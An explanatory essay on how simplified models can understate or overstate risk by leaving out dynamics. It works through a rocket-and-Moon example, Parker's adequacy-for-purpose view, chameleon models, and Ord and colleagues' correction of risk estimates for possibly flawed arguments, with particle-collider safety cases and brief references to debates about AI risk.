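# Over-Simplified Models and the Risks They Leave Out

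## The rocket example and the terms of the question

A model is a simplified description of a system, usually a mathematical one, that people use to work out what the system would do. Engineers, epidemiologists and economists use models to estimate risks, often because a real trial would cost too much or come too late to help. Models are useful because they are simple, since a description that included everything would be as hard to study as the system itself. But a dangerous system can look safe if an analyst leaves out the process that would cause the harm, and a model that omits the real system's safeguards shows more danger than there is. The question is when an omission makes a risk look smaller or larger than it is, and how an analyst can find out whether something crucial to the conclusion is missing.

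### Alice's rocket

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, imagine two people who disagree about a Moon landing. Alice has built a rocket and is sure that it will land on the Moon. Bob expects it to fail. In a longer version of the story, by Vojtech Kovarik alone, Bob admits that he does not know exactly what the rocket will do, but he has many arguments against it. One simple argument is that the rocket points straight at the Moon at launch and cannot steer afterwards. The Moon will have moved by the time the rocket reaches that spot, so the rocket will miss.

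Alice finds this plausible but not decisive, because a fast enough rocket would arrive before the Moon had moved out of the way. Bob grants the point. Since the answer now depends on the rocket's speed, they agree to build a model, put in the right data and see whether the model rocket hits the model Moon. They still have to choose the model. A realistic one might need mathematics that neither of them understands, and Kovarik and colleagues add that Alice and Bob may live in a world where calculus hasn't been invented. So they need a cruder model that they can still use to check whether Bob's argument works.

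### The arithmetic

The story comes without numbers, but they are easy to supply. Let the Moon's centre lie at a distance D from the launch site, and let the Moon move at a steady speed u, at right angles to the rocket's path. The rocket flies in a straight line at a constant speed v, towards the point where the Moon's centre stood at launch. The trip takes a time D/v, and in that time the Moon moves a distance u × D/v. If R is the Moon's radius, the rocket hits only when

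u × D / v < R, which is the same as v > u × D / R.

NASA's fact sheet *Compare Earth and the Moon* lists the Moon's mean distance from Earth as 384,400 km, its mean orbital speed as 3,680.5 km/h (about 1.02 km/s) and its radius as 1,737.5 km. A rocket flying at 11 km/s, slightly less than the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity, would take about 9.7 hours to cover that distance. In that time the Moon moves about 36,000 km, roughly ten times its own diameter, so the rocket misses it.

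To hit the Moon, the rocket would have to arrive within about 28 minutes, before the Moon had moved the length of its own radius. That requires a speed of roughly 226 km/s. According to NASA, the record speed of the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that studies the Sun from close by, is 687,000 km/h, or about 191 km/s, and the Sun's gravity accelerated it to that speed. Alice's rocket would have to travel almost a fifth faster, starting from the Earth.

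| Rocket's speed | Length of trip | Distance the Moon moves | Result if the Moon moves | Result if the Moon stands still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 km/s | 9.7 hours | 35,700 km | miss | hit |
| 50 km/s | 2.1 hours | 7,900 km | miss | hit |
| 191 km/s | 34 minutes | 2,060 km | miss | hit |
| 230 km/s | 28 minutes | 1,710 km | hit | hit |
| 300 km/s | 21 minutes | 1,310 km | hit | hit |

The calculation does not include gravity, and real spacecraft neither keep a constant speed nor travel in straight lines. In April 2026 the crewed Artemis II mission left Earth orbit at around 22,670 miles per hour, or 10.1 km/s, with the Moon about 246,000 miles away. At a constant speed it would have covered that distance in 11 hours. It needed almost three days just to reach the region where the Moon's pull outweighs the Earth's, according to Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission just committed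 to leaving Earth orbit*. The Earth's gravity slows a spacecraft on the way out, so leaving it out of the model gives the Moon less than ten hours to move away instead of days. Alice's rocket misses even so, and including the Earth's gravity would only make the miss worse. The Moon's own gravity would reduce the miss a little, but by nowhere near ten diameters. The crude model is therefore good enough to test Bob's argument.

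### Errors in the numbers and errors in the form

Suppose Alice prefers another model, with the same rocket and distance but a stationary Moon. The rocket now flies to the Moon's centre whatever its speed, as the last column of the table shows. Even at walking pace, it would hit the Moon after almost nine years.

A dynamic is a process by which something in the system changes or responds, such as the Moon's motion along its orbit. In the fixed-Moon model, this motion is an omitted dynamic, meaning one that occurs in the real system but that the model cannot represent. The hit Alice gets from this model therefore doesn't answer Bob, because she would get the same hit whether he was right or wrong.

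Better data would not fix this, though it can reduce some kinds of doubt. One is parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into a model whose form the analyst takes as right. Alice has some because the Moon's distance varies between about 363,300 and 405,500 km over each orbit. This uncertainty matters very little in the model with a moving Moon. When the Moon is nearer, the rocket's flight is shorter but the Moon travels faster (1.076 km/s at its closest, against 0.964 km/s at its farthest). The two effects almost cancel, so the Moon moves about 35,500 km during the flight of an 11 km/s rocket at either extreme.

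In the fixed-Moon model, distance and speed affect when the rocket arrives but not whether it hits the Moon. Alice could measure the distance to the nearest metre and the engine's thrust to the nearest newton, and she would get a more exact arrival time, but the real rocket would still miss. A common way to check a result is to vary the inputs and see whether it changes. That check would mislead her here, because ten thousand runs with different distances and speeds would all predict a hit, and every one of them would assume that the Moon stays still.

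The fixed-Moon model has a structural error, an error in the model's form that no choice of numbers can fully repair. Alice could partly repair it by entering a false launch direction, about 5.3 degrees off, so that the model gives the correct miss for a rocket at 11 km/s. But with the same false direction, the model would also give a miss of 36,000 km for a rocket at 300 km/s, which should hit. The patch works for the one case she fitted it to, and it contradicts her knowledge that the rocket points at the Moon.

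The two kinds of error are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. One could describe the fixed-Moon model as a moving-Moon model with the Moon's speed set to zero, which makes the mistake look like a wrong number. The difference is that when a model has an entry for the Moon's speed, anyone who checks the inputs will see the zero and may question it, whereas a model that treats the Moon as just a point on a page has no such entry to check.

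### Other ways to miss, and ways to be saved

Bob's argument concerns one failure mode, or way the system can go wrong. The rocket might also explode soon after launch or collide with a satellite. A rocket at 230 km/s hits in the moving-Moon model, but this shows only that it escapes the failure mode Bob had in mind. Somebody who read the result as "no risk" would undercount the risk, meaning they would underestimate its probability or size because the model leaves out some failure modes.

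Ranger 3, launched in January 1962 as the first American attempt to land a probe on the Moon, missed by almost the same distance as the rocket in the example, but for quite different reasons. According to NASA's *Ranger 3*, faulty transistors in the launch vehicle's guidance system sent the probe off too fast, and an incorrect course change followed. The probe arrived 14 hours early and missed the Moon by 36,793 km, even though its planners had accounted for the Moon's motion. That motion still made the speed error matter. The Moon travels about 51,500 km in 14 hours, so a probe that early arrives while the Moon is still well short of the meeting point. If the Moon were fixed, an error in speed alone would have done no harm. A fixed-Moon model would therefore have hidden part of the danger from bad transistors, as well as the danger Bob describes.

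Omissions can also make a risk look too large. A protective dynamic is one that makes failure less likely, such as a pilot steering back on course. Alice's rocket is stipulated to have none, but real missions do. The flight plan for Artemis II included engine burns to correct the path on the way out, and NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 3* (2026) reports that flight controllers cancelled the first, with the spacecraft on a precise trajectory. A model of that flight without steering would show small launch errors becoming misses, even though the crew and controllers would have had several chances to prevent them. Planners can also account for the Moon's motion from the start when choosing where to aim. Oikofuge's *How Apollo Got To The Moon* explains that the Apollo missions had to "lead" the Moon, heading for where it would be about three days after the spacecraft left the Earth.

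### Which omissions matter

Every model leaves things out, so an omission is not in itself an objection. The moving-Moon model has two dimensions and no gravity, and rocket engineers mostly do without the theory of relativity. Whether an omission is harmless or serious depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw, as the two rocket models show. Suppose Alice wants to know how long the trip will take. The Moon's motion hardly matters here, and both models give 9.7 hours for a rocket at 11 km/s. Both are badly wrong because they leave out gravity, which makes the trip take days instead of hours. Leaving out gravity made no difference to the verdict on Bob's argument, so a general grade for accuracy would not tell Alice which of her conclusions she can trust.

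Kovarik and colleagues point out that adding the Moon's motion, the most obvious omission, would still not settle the dispute if the model left out the Moon's diameter. At 230 km/s, the Moon moves about 1,710 km during the flight, and whether the rocket hits it depends on how big the Moon is.

Kovarik took the setting from a fictional dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, published in 2018. Its characters live in a world without celestial mechanics and argue about the "rocket alignment problem", which is that nobody knows how to point a rocket so that it gets to the Moon. Yudkowsky wrote it to defend a style of research that begins with drastically simplified problems. Kovarik instead addresses what a simplified model has to contain before it can count for or against a particular argument. He uses Alice and Bob as a metaphor for disputes over whether plans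 to align AI (to make it pursue the goals its designers intend) will succeed, but he means the principle to apply to models of anything.

Kovarik also concedes that the principle sounds obvious, and it is obvious in the Moon example, because everyone knows that the Moon moves and Bob says so. He thinks the mistake is easy to make when people state their arguments less explicitly than Bob does, or when they use a model built for one purpose to support a broader claim. As a reviewer, he has repeatedly seen research papers draw strong conclusions about a subject that, in his view, depended on a dynamic their model could not express.

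## What a model can show about a dynamic it leaves out

Kovarik and colleagues set out a method for cases where the missing dynamic is less obvious than the Moon's motion. The method only rules models out. In his longer version of the story, Kovarik says he doesn't know what a general procedure for finding good models would look like.

### One argument at a time

Alice and Bob begin with one argument about whether the rocket will land, rather than the full question. The rocket might miss because of chemistry or stray satellites, which neither of them can study. But if the design is poor enough, many separate arguments will lead to the same conclusion, and they can choose the one that is easiest to check.

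They then break the argument into premises. Bob's has three:

- A1: the rocket points directly at the Moon at launch.
- A2: the Moon will move away from where it was.
- A3: the rocket is too slow to get there before this happens.

For each premise, Alice and Bob list the necessary conditions, which are what a model must be able to express to be relevant to that premise. They reject any model that fails one of these conditions. The table shows whether three models meet the conditions and gives each model's results for a slow and a fast rocket.

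| | Fixed Moon | Moving Moon without a size | Moving Moon with a radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: directions of the rocket and the Moon | yes | yes | yes |
| A2: a change in the Moon's position | no | yes | yes |
| A3: time the rocket takes to reach the Moon's first position | yes | yes | yes |
| Result at 11 km/s | hit | miss | miss |
| Result at 300 km/s | hit | miss | hit |

The fixed-Moon model fails the second condition, so Alice and Bob can discard it without collecting any data or running it once.

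For any argument, Kovarik and colleagues also require that the modeller at least tried to make the model reflect reality. Someone who made up a number for the Moon's speed would meet the other conditions but learn nothing. The mathematical description of chess meets this condition as a model of the board game, but not as a metaphor for war between two medieval kingdoms. Readers can check the other conditions from the model alone, but to check this one they need to know something about how the model was made.

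### A model that passes and still fails

The middle column of the table shows Kovarik's second model, in which the Moon moves but has no diameter. This model meets every condition on the list. But the speed a rocket needs to hit the Moon is u × D / R, which grows without limit as the Moon's radius R shrinks to zero. The model therefore always gives Bob's answer, a miss, even for a rocket at 300 km/s that would really hit. The fixed-Moon model always gives Alice's answer, a hit.

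Arguably, the second model should not have passed. In the longer version, Kovarik words the third condition more fully and also requires some way to track how long the Moon takes to move away from its first position. A point leaves its position as soon as it moves, so a strict reader might say that the model cannot represent "moving away" in any useful sense. Kovarik counts it as passing, but he concedes that the conditions are very sensitive to how someone phrases the argument. From the bare sentence "the rocket will miss because the Moon moves", he derives only the condition that the model must contain a Moon that can move. A model without a rocket would meet that condition. If Bob had said that the Moon will have moved by more than its own radius, the conditions would have included the Moon's diameter from the start.

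The conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient. Kovarik and colleagues claim that writing them down makes it easier to notice what else is missing, such as the diameter. That seems plausible, but they report no trial showing that people with a list notice more than people without one.

The conditions apply only to what Kovarik calls "straightforward evaluation", which means modelling the dynamics the argument describes, putting in the data and looking at the result. People can also evaluate arguments in other ways. If Alice launches her rocket and it lands, everyone will know that something in Bob's argument was wrong, even without a model of the Moon's orbit. Kovarik expected most of the disagreement with his post to come from different readings of "straightforward evaluation", and he asked readers for a better phrase.

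Deciding whether Bob's objection holds doesn't settle whether the rocket will land. The rocket could escape the objection and still fail in some other way. It could also land even if the objection holds, for some reason outside the argument. Kovarik's examples include extraordinary luck, aliens who teleport the rocket and a Moon that works as a magnet for rockets. He doubts that the method can bring people with very different initial expectations to agree on hard topics.

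### Splitting the work between simpler models

A model that must meet many conditions at once soon becomes too complicated to solve. Kovarik and colleagues mention that a question can instead be divided into independent parts, each studied with a manageable model. They don't apply this to the rocket, but it is easy to do. Alice can check A1 by looking along the rocket's body, and A2 by watching the Moon against the stars for a night. For A3 she needs the length of the trip, which the fixed-Moon model gives as 9.7 hours at 11 km/s. An almanac then gives the distance the Moon covers in that time. The fixed-Moon model thus helps her correctly conclude that the rocket will miss, even though it was useless for testing the argument as a whole.

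This works because the Moon follows the same path whether or not anyone launches a rocket at it. If a pilot kept the rocket pointed at the Moon, the rocket's course would depend on the Moon's motion, and Alice could no longer calculate the two paths separately and then combine them. An analyst who splits a problem into parts has to know that the parts don't affect each other, and that is a claim about which dynamics exist.

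A commenter on Kovarik's post agreed with him but doubted that the post would persuade anyone who didn't already see the problem. The commenter complained that people with a favourite model, when told it holds only if A and B are true, insist that this is the most likely case and go on refining the model. The commenter would prefer a list of cases: one model if A and B both hold, another if only A holds, and an admission that some of the other cases have no model yet. People could then argue about how probable each case is. For the rocket, the list might start with speeds above 226 km/s, where the fixed-Moon model gives the right answer. Slower rockets that can't steer need a model with a moving Moon. For rockets that can steer, the list would include a note that Alice and Bob have no model.

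### Adequate for which purpose

People also use models for purposes other than testing arguments. The philosopher of science Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a stated purpose rather than by a general score for how closely it resembles its target. Her reason is partly practical, since users who think that good results have "confirmed the model" tend to trust its other results too, including those that its simplifications make unreliable.

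Parker defines adequacy in a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, a model is adequate for a purpose on one occasion if using it then achieves the purpose. In the stronger sense, it is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Suppose Alice uses the fixed-Moon model to predict that her rocket, flying at 230 km/s, will hit. The rocket hits, so the model was adequate on that occasion, though it would mislead her about almost any rocket that anyone could build. Parker also allows the purpose to include getting the answer for roughly the right reasons, by accounting for the main factors that decide the outcome. The fixed-Moon model fails by that standard even when its prediction comes true.

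Her clearest case of a disqualifying omission resembles the fixed Moon. Some climate models have a "slab" ocean, which does not represent the ocean's internal dynamics at all. Anyone who knows this can be very confident, before seeing any results, that such a model will not show how those dynamics will change as greenhouse gases accumulate. The same model might be adequate for another purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference talk, gives an example from CMIP6, a large international set of climate models. Climate scientists gave some of these models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

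Parker's view is more tolerant of omissions than Kovarik's principle might suggest. Modellers sometimes leave out a process they know to be real so that they can learn how much it contributes. Alice could measure the effect of the Moon's motion by comparing the results of the fixed-Moon and moving-Moon models, and she would need the inaccurate model to do so. A modeller who only wants good predictions may also accept large errors in one component if another component compensates for them, and forecasters routinely correct the output of weather models for known biases. In such cases a missing dynamic doesn't settle whether the model is adequate, and its record of predictions may matter more. But that record can't be used to tell whether a particular mechanism causes failure if the model leaves the mechanism out.

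A model's adequacy also depends on who uses it. A full simulation of the solar system would meet all of Kovarik's conditions but would be useless to Alice and Bob if they couldn't understand it. Parker gives the example of equations too complex for users to pick out the explanation they were looking for.

The most direct way to test whether a model is adequate is to use it as intended on a sample of cases and count the successes. This suits wind-farm forecasts, where tomorrow's output soon shows whether today's prediction was right, but it doesn't suit disasters. Parker points out that scientists do not want to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to learn whether their model of drifting radioactive material works. They can test it on other materials released in other places, but if the land there is flat and the land around the reactor is hilly, success will support the model only weakly.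 The model could leave out a dynamic that hills produce, and those tests would not reveal it.

A later handbook chapter by Parker, also called *Model Evaluation*, lists further obstacles, including scarce observations and models too opaque for their users to follow. It acknowledges that confident conclusions about a model's quality are sometimes hard to reach. When a model can't be tested directly, the list of what it contains is a large part of the evidence.

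### When failure in a simple model carries over

People often treat failure in a simplified model as stronger evidence than success in one. Yudkowsky's rocket dialogue, on the website of MIRI (the AI research institute he founded), expresses this view clearly. Beth works at a fictional rocketry institute with the same initials. Her group's calculations leave out the atmosphere and assume that rockets fly in perfectly straight lines. They still strongly suggest that pointing a rocket's nose at the Moon will not get it there, and Beth says the complexity of the real world "doesn't exactly make it any easier".

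She draws a much weaker conclusion from success. If her group could prove that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum, there would be a nonzero chance that engineers could add steering jets and get there in practice. She would give a thoroughly solid idea about an 85% chance of working under the best conditions, and an idea that merely sounds plausible roughly no chance. These figures are a fictional character's opinion about an unusually difficult field and aren't based on data.

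Alfonso, the sceptic in the dialogue, thinks that Beth has left out the pilot, who would keep the Moon in view and steer back whenever the craft went off course. In the crude model from the rocket example, Alfonso would be right. A rocket at 11 km/s is about eleven times as fast as the Moon, so it would always catch up if it could turn freely. Adding steering, which is a protective dynamic, changes the model's result from a certain miss to a certain hit.

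Beth suspects that fins may stop working at great heights, and that a pilot up there could correct a good course but not rescue a bad one. Some arithmetic supports her. Making up a miss of about 36,000 km would take roughly 1 km/s of sideways speed if the pilot acted straight after launch, about 2 km/s halfway there, and more than 9 km/s with an hour to go. Fins push against air, so in space they would supply none of this speed. Alfonso was relying on a safeguard he knew from aeroplanes, and whether it would save the rocket depends on the hardware and on how early the pilot uses it.

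Beth's inference is valid when adding the omitted dynamics, in whatever combination they occur, can never turn a miss into a hit. Showing that each would do harm by itself is not enough, because their effects can cancel out. For example, a stuck thruster that pushed the rocket 36,000 km to one side would make a well-aimed shot at a fixed Moon miss, but if the Moon had moved the same distance in the same direction, the rocket would hit it.

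Conversely, if the omitted dynamics can only help, whatever succeeds in the model will also succeed in reality, but something that fails in the model might still succeed in reality.

| What the omitted dynamics can do | The model shows failure | The model shows success |
|---|---|---|
| Only make matters worse | The real system fails too | Undecided |
| Only help | Undecided | The real system succeeds too |
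| Either | Undecided | Undecided |

Most real problems belong in the last row, but an analyst can sometimes do better by bounding how much the omitted dynamics could help. The moving-Moon model's result for the slow rocket holds even though the model omits the Moon's gravity, because that gravity could help only a little. Alice could defend a hit in the same way if she could show that everything harmful she had left out was too small to matter. In both cases, the analyst has to know something about the omitted dynamics from outside the model, because running the model more times won't provide it.

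A weaker, probabilistic argument also supports Beth's side. The Moon covers about one part in 200,000 of the whole sky as seen from Earth, so a random knock will easily push a rocket off a course to the Moon but will hardly ever push one onto it. Similarly, when success means hitting a small target and the omitted dynamics are unrelated to it, they are much more likely to do harm than good. The argument no longer holds if some of the omitted dynamics respond to error, as a pilot does.

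Yudkowsky argued on a podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. He said that he must be wrong about something, and compared this to building a rocket for the first time. An error would be no surprise, but it would be surprising if the error made the rocket "go twice as high, on half the fuel". Pope (2023), an AI alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, considers two readings of this remark in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. If it is about optimists being wrong, Pope does not dispute its logic, although he objects to rocket analogies for AI in general. If it is about Yudkowsky himself being wrong, Pope calls it an extremely serious mistake.

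Pope's reason is that an error in an engineer's case for a rocket should lower everyone's confidence in it, while an error in an outside critic's case against the rocket should raise that confidence. The only exception he could think of was someone who had started with a far gloomier view, such as a one-in-a-million chance of survival, and had raised it to one in ten thousand because of the evidence. Errors in that evidence would be a reason to lower the estimate again. Pope saw no sign of this position in anything else Yudkowsky had said.

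In the discussion that followed, one commenter supported Pope with the example of re-entry. Someone judging the difficulty of spaceflight in advance might notice that the heat of re-entry would destroy the ship but fail to foresee that engineers would invent better heat-resistant tiles, and so be too pessimistic. Another commenter thought this missed Yudkowsky's point that people rarely solve a technical problem by accident. Edison thought hard about what to use for the filament of his lamp, and it still took decades for tungsten to replace his choice. But the same commenter conceded that outside observers quite often overestimate difficulty, and wished Yudkowsky had addressed that.

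I think Pope is right about the logic, on the reading he objects to.

The two commenters were describing different things. A finished design works only within narrow limits, so most unplanned changes will harm it, whereas a prediction of failure can be wrong because the forecaster didn't think of a remedy. Pope gives an example from machine learning. Classical learning theory led researchers to expect that very large neural networks would memorise their training data and fail on anything new. The failure predicted by this simplified theory did not occur in the real networks, which generalised well, and theorists began to revise their assumptions only afterwards. Other critics reject the picture of a small target because they think an AI's values can tolerate far more error than a rocket's course can. The rocket example cannot settle whether they are right, because their claim is about AI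 systems.

### How assumptions get lost

So far Alice and Bob have known what their models assume, but other people often hear a model's conclusion without its assumptions. In *Chameleons*, the finance scholar Pfleiderer (2020) calls a model a "chameleon" if its assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but people apply its conclusions to the economy without enough criticism.

Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes Pfleiderer's account of how people come to treat a model's conclusion as a claim about the world. An author, Q, builds a model on assumptions that nobody would dismiss out of hand, perhaps only to explore what follows from them. Pfleiderer calls this a bookshelf model. Other people then write that "Q shows that X", which is shorthand for saying that X follows from certain assumptions, but some readers start to treat X as plausible in the real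 world. When a sceptic questions the assumptions, defenders reply that all models have unrealistic ones, or that X is an empirical matter and everyone must take it seriously until tests have rejected it.

Suppose Alice publishes a proof that a rocket pointed at a target will reach it, and she states openly that the target stands still. Someone then cites her as having shown that well-aimed rockets reach the Moon. When Bob objects that the Moon moves, someone replies that every model simplifies. That is true, but someone could say the same of any omission, so it is no reason to think this one is harmless.

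Pfleiderer wants models to pass through a "real world filter" before anyone applies them. The blogger himaginary (2014) reproduces Pfleiderer's list of questions for doing this in *カメレオン*. They include whether the story behind the model captures what is important, whether important factors are missing, and whether the model's economic agents do things that real ones probably couldn't.

The opposing view, which economists associate with Milton Friedman, is that we should judge a model by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. Parker's point about errors that cancel gives this view some support, at least where predictions are frequent and easy to check. Some macroeconomists object that a reality filter can cause problems, and prefer empirical tests wherever possible. But for a rare disaster, we may be unable to check a model's predictions until it is too late, and to assume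 that X is harmless until then would mean accepting the risk.

Parker's approach has a related weakness when the producers of something are far removed from its users. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that this separation can keep adequacy for purpose from being a good way to evaluate data models. Her argument is about processed data, not theories, but Q is in much the same position and cannot vouch for a use that someone else thinks of years later.

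Pfleiderer's filter and Kovarik's conditions would both reject Alice's model because its Moon is fixed. The filter relies on what people know about the world and leaves them to judge which factors are important. Kovarik's conditions take that judgement from a stated argument, which makes them more definite, but someone must have made the argument. If Bob had never mentioned that the Moon moves, the conditions would not have required a moving Moon, and her model would have passed.

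## How much a possible missing dynamic changes a risk estimate

Analysts can't model a dynamic they haven't thought of, but they can allow for the chance that their model lacks something important. Elementary probability shows how much that chance should change an estimate. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works this out for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely.

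### The formula

Let X mean that the disaster happens, and A that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the disaster can happen in two ways that exclude each other:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

Write P(X|A) for the probability of X given A. The probability that both hold is P(X|A) × P(A), and the same step works for the second term, which gives

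P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only the in-model probability, P(X|A), which is the probability of the disaster if the model and the argument built on it are sound. Decision-makers need the overall probability, P(X), which also accounts for the chance that the model or the argument is wrong.

Suppose a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, and a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader thinks disaster unlikely even then, and puts that at one in a thousand too. The formula gives

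P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the report was flawed, rather than that a one in a billion event had occurred.

An in-model probability of zero does not remove the risk either. In Alice's fixed-Moon model, a well-aimed rocket cannot miss, so the first term is zero, but the second term is as large as before.

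Ord and colleagues use retractions to argue that a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not too pessimistic. An analysis of biomedical papers found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. It estimated that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher. But a flawed paper can still have a true conclusion, and Ord and colleagues concede that physics may be less prone to error than biomedicine.

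### When the correction matters

Subtracting the in-model probability from both sides gives the size of the correction:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(not A) × [P(X|not A) − P(X|A)].

The change in the risk estimate equals the chance that the model is flawed multiplied by the difference between the risk if it is flawed and the risk if it is sound. The table keeps the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand and varies the two risks.

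| In-model probability | Overall probability if a flaw leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster | Overall probability if a flaw leaves a 1 in 10 chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 910 |
| 10% | 9.99% | 10% |

The correction multiplies the risk by a thousand or more in the top row. In the bottom row it is too small to show after rounding, and in one case it slightly lowers the estimate. Ord and colleagues make the same contrast with a small addition that turns 10% into 10.001% but doubles 0.001% to 0.002%. They add that the exercise is worth doing only when the stakes are high, so an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves study but the same chance of a house fire doesn't.

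A moderate risk estimate needs little correction for a missing dynamic only if the model is unlikely to have left one out. If a model puts the risk of disaster at 10%, but an analyst sees a 30% chance that it lacks something crucial and a 50% chance of disaster in that case, the overall risk is 22%. For a new or poorly understood system, a 30% chance of such a flaw may be more realistic than one in a thousand.

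### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three parts: the background theory is adequate (T), the model derived from it is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). By "adequate" they mean accurate enough for the purpose, much as Parker does. If slips in calculation have nothing to do with the quality of the theory or the model, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

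They prefer this to the usual division between model and parameter uncertainty, which does not cover arithmetic errors or a failure of the background theory.

For Alice's rocket, the theory is the mechanics of moving bodies, the model is the choice of which bodies to include and which of them move, and the calculation is dividing distance by speed. Leaving out a dynamic is normally a failure of the model. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example, since its designers understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. If nobody yet knows that the dynamic exists, the fault lies in the theory. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out radioactive heating, which no one had discovered. Leaving it out today would be a failure of the model.

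The distinction affects which checks are worth making. Calculation errors are common. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1–2% of doses are wrong, and Ord and colleagues think one error in a thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. Having others redo the work catches many of these errors, but anyone who redoes Alice's fixed-Moon calculation will also predict a hit. Suppose the theory and the calculation each have a 99.9% chance of being right, and the model has a 99% chance. The argument then has a 98.8% chance of being sound, and removing all calculation errors would raise that only to 98.9%.

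### When the missing dynamic has a name

The formula puts everything the analyst may have missed into a single term. Once somebody names the dynamic, a more specific calculation is possible.

Take a model that gives a mission a 1% chance of failing. Engineers then discover a cause of failure that the model leaves out, independent of the others, with a 5% chance of destroying the mission. The mission succeeds only if it escapes both, so the total risk is

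1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 5.95%.

This is a little under 6% because both causes may occur on the same mission. The total would be 6% if they could never coincide, and 5% if the first occurred only when the second did. How the two causes are related affects this estimate far less than whether the model includes the second cause at all.

Suppose the model's only omission is a protective dynamic, such as a crew that rescues four out of five missions that would otherwise fail. The true risk is then 1% × 1/5 = 0.2%, so the model's 1% estimate is five times too high.

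A model can make both mistakes. If the crew can deal with either cause of failure, the true risk is 5.95% × 1/5, or 1.19%. Anyone who compared the model's 1% with the record of past missions would think it roughly right. But on the first flight without a crew, the risk would be 5.95%, about six times the model's estimate.

When the in-model risk is low, leaving out a danger can distort the estimate much more than leaving out a safeguard. If the model gives a risk of 1%, omitting a safeguard can overstate the risk by at most one percentage point, while omitting a danger can understate it by up to 99. The effects also differ when an analyst only suspects that something is missing. A 10% credence in the extra cause of failure raises the estimate from 1% to about 1.5%, while the same credence in the crew's rescues lowers it to 0.92%.

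*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a formula that covers both kinds. It multiplies the probability of a specified catastrophe by the chance that humanity then fails to avoid an existential outcome, such as extinction. It then adds the probability of reaching such an outcome without that catastrophe, for example through a gradual and permanent loss of human control. An analyst who drops this last term is assuming that it is zero. The paper offers no estimates of its own, but with the numbers above, a catastrophe with a 1% probability and a 20% chance of leading to an existential outcome contributes 0.2%, and a 5% risk by other routes brings the total to 5.2%.

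### Thirty steps and a missed flaw

Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as their real-world test case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of strange matter. If strange matter is more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged strangelet could attract atomic nuclei and convert them until it consumed the Earth.

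The usual safety argument, that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars, is incomplete. A strangelet that a cosmic ray knocks out of the Moon would be moving fast and might pass through harmlessly, while one from a head-on collision in a machine could be slow. In 1999 Dar, De Rújula and colleagues therefore looked at collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets from these collisions, and newly forming stars would absorb them. Dangerous strangelets would destroy those stars, so the observed number of supernovae limits how many there can be. From this limit, they calculated a risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

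The argument for that number has about 30 steps. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to establish. Even a single step's chance of error would exceed that risk. The 0.3% is the chance of a mistake, which might be harmless, and not the chance of a disaster.

The earlier model mistakenly left out a selection effect, and no one noticed until the collider had been running for five years. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only observe a planet that has survived. If the laws of nature allowed collisions to destroy planets, the few remaining observers would see much the same evidence of safety as we do. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect with data on when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

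The corrected limit was lower than the original. Ord and colleagues stress that experts had relied on a flawed report, which is a fair point about P(not A). But the episode is reassuring about P(X|not A), because the conclusion still held after the flaw was found. However, the corrected argument has its own assumptions, including a complex model of planet formation.

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN was microscopic black holes. The theoretical papers that Ord and colleagues found mostly assumed that these would evaporate at once. In a 2008 safety analysis, Giddings and Mangano did not rely on that assumption alone. They first argued that several physical theories predict rapid evaporation. If those theories are all wrong, their second argument was that lasting black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped the charged ones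 made by cosmic rays, evidently without harm. If that argument also fails, their third was that lasting, neutral black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Mangano mentioned odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis of collider risk. That figure may be defensible as the probability of disaster if the model is correct, but treating it as the overall probability would require near-impossible confidence that no mistake in the physics leaves any danger.

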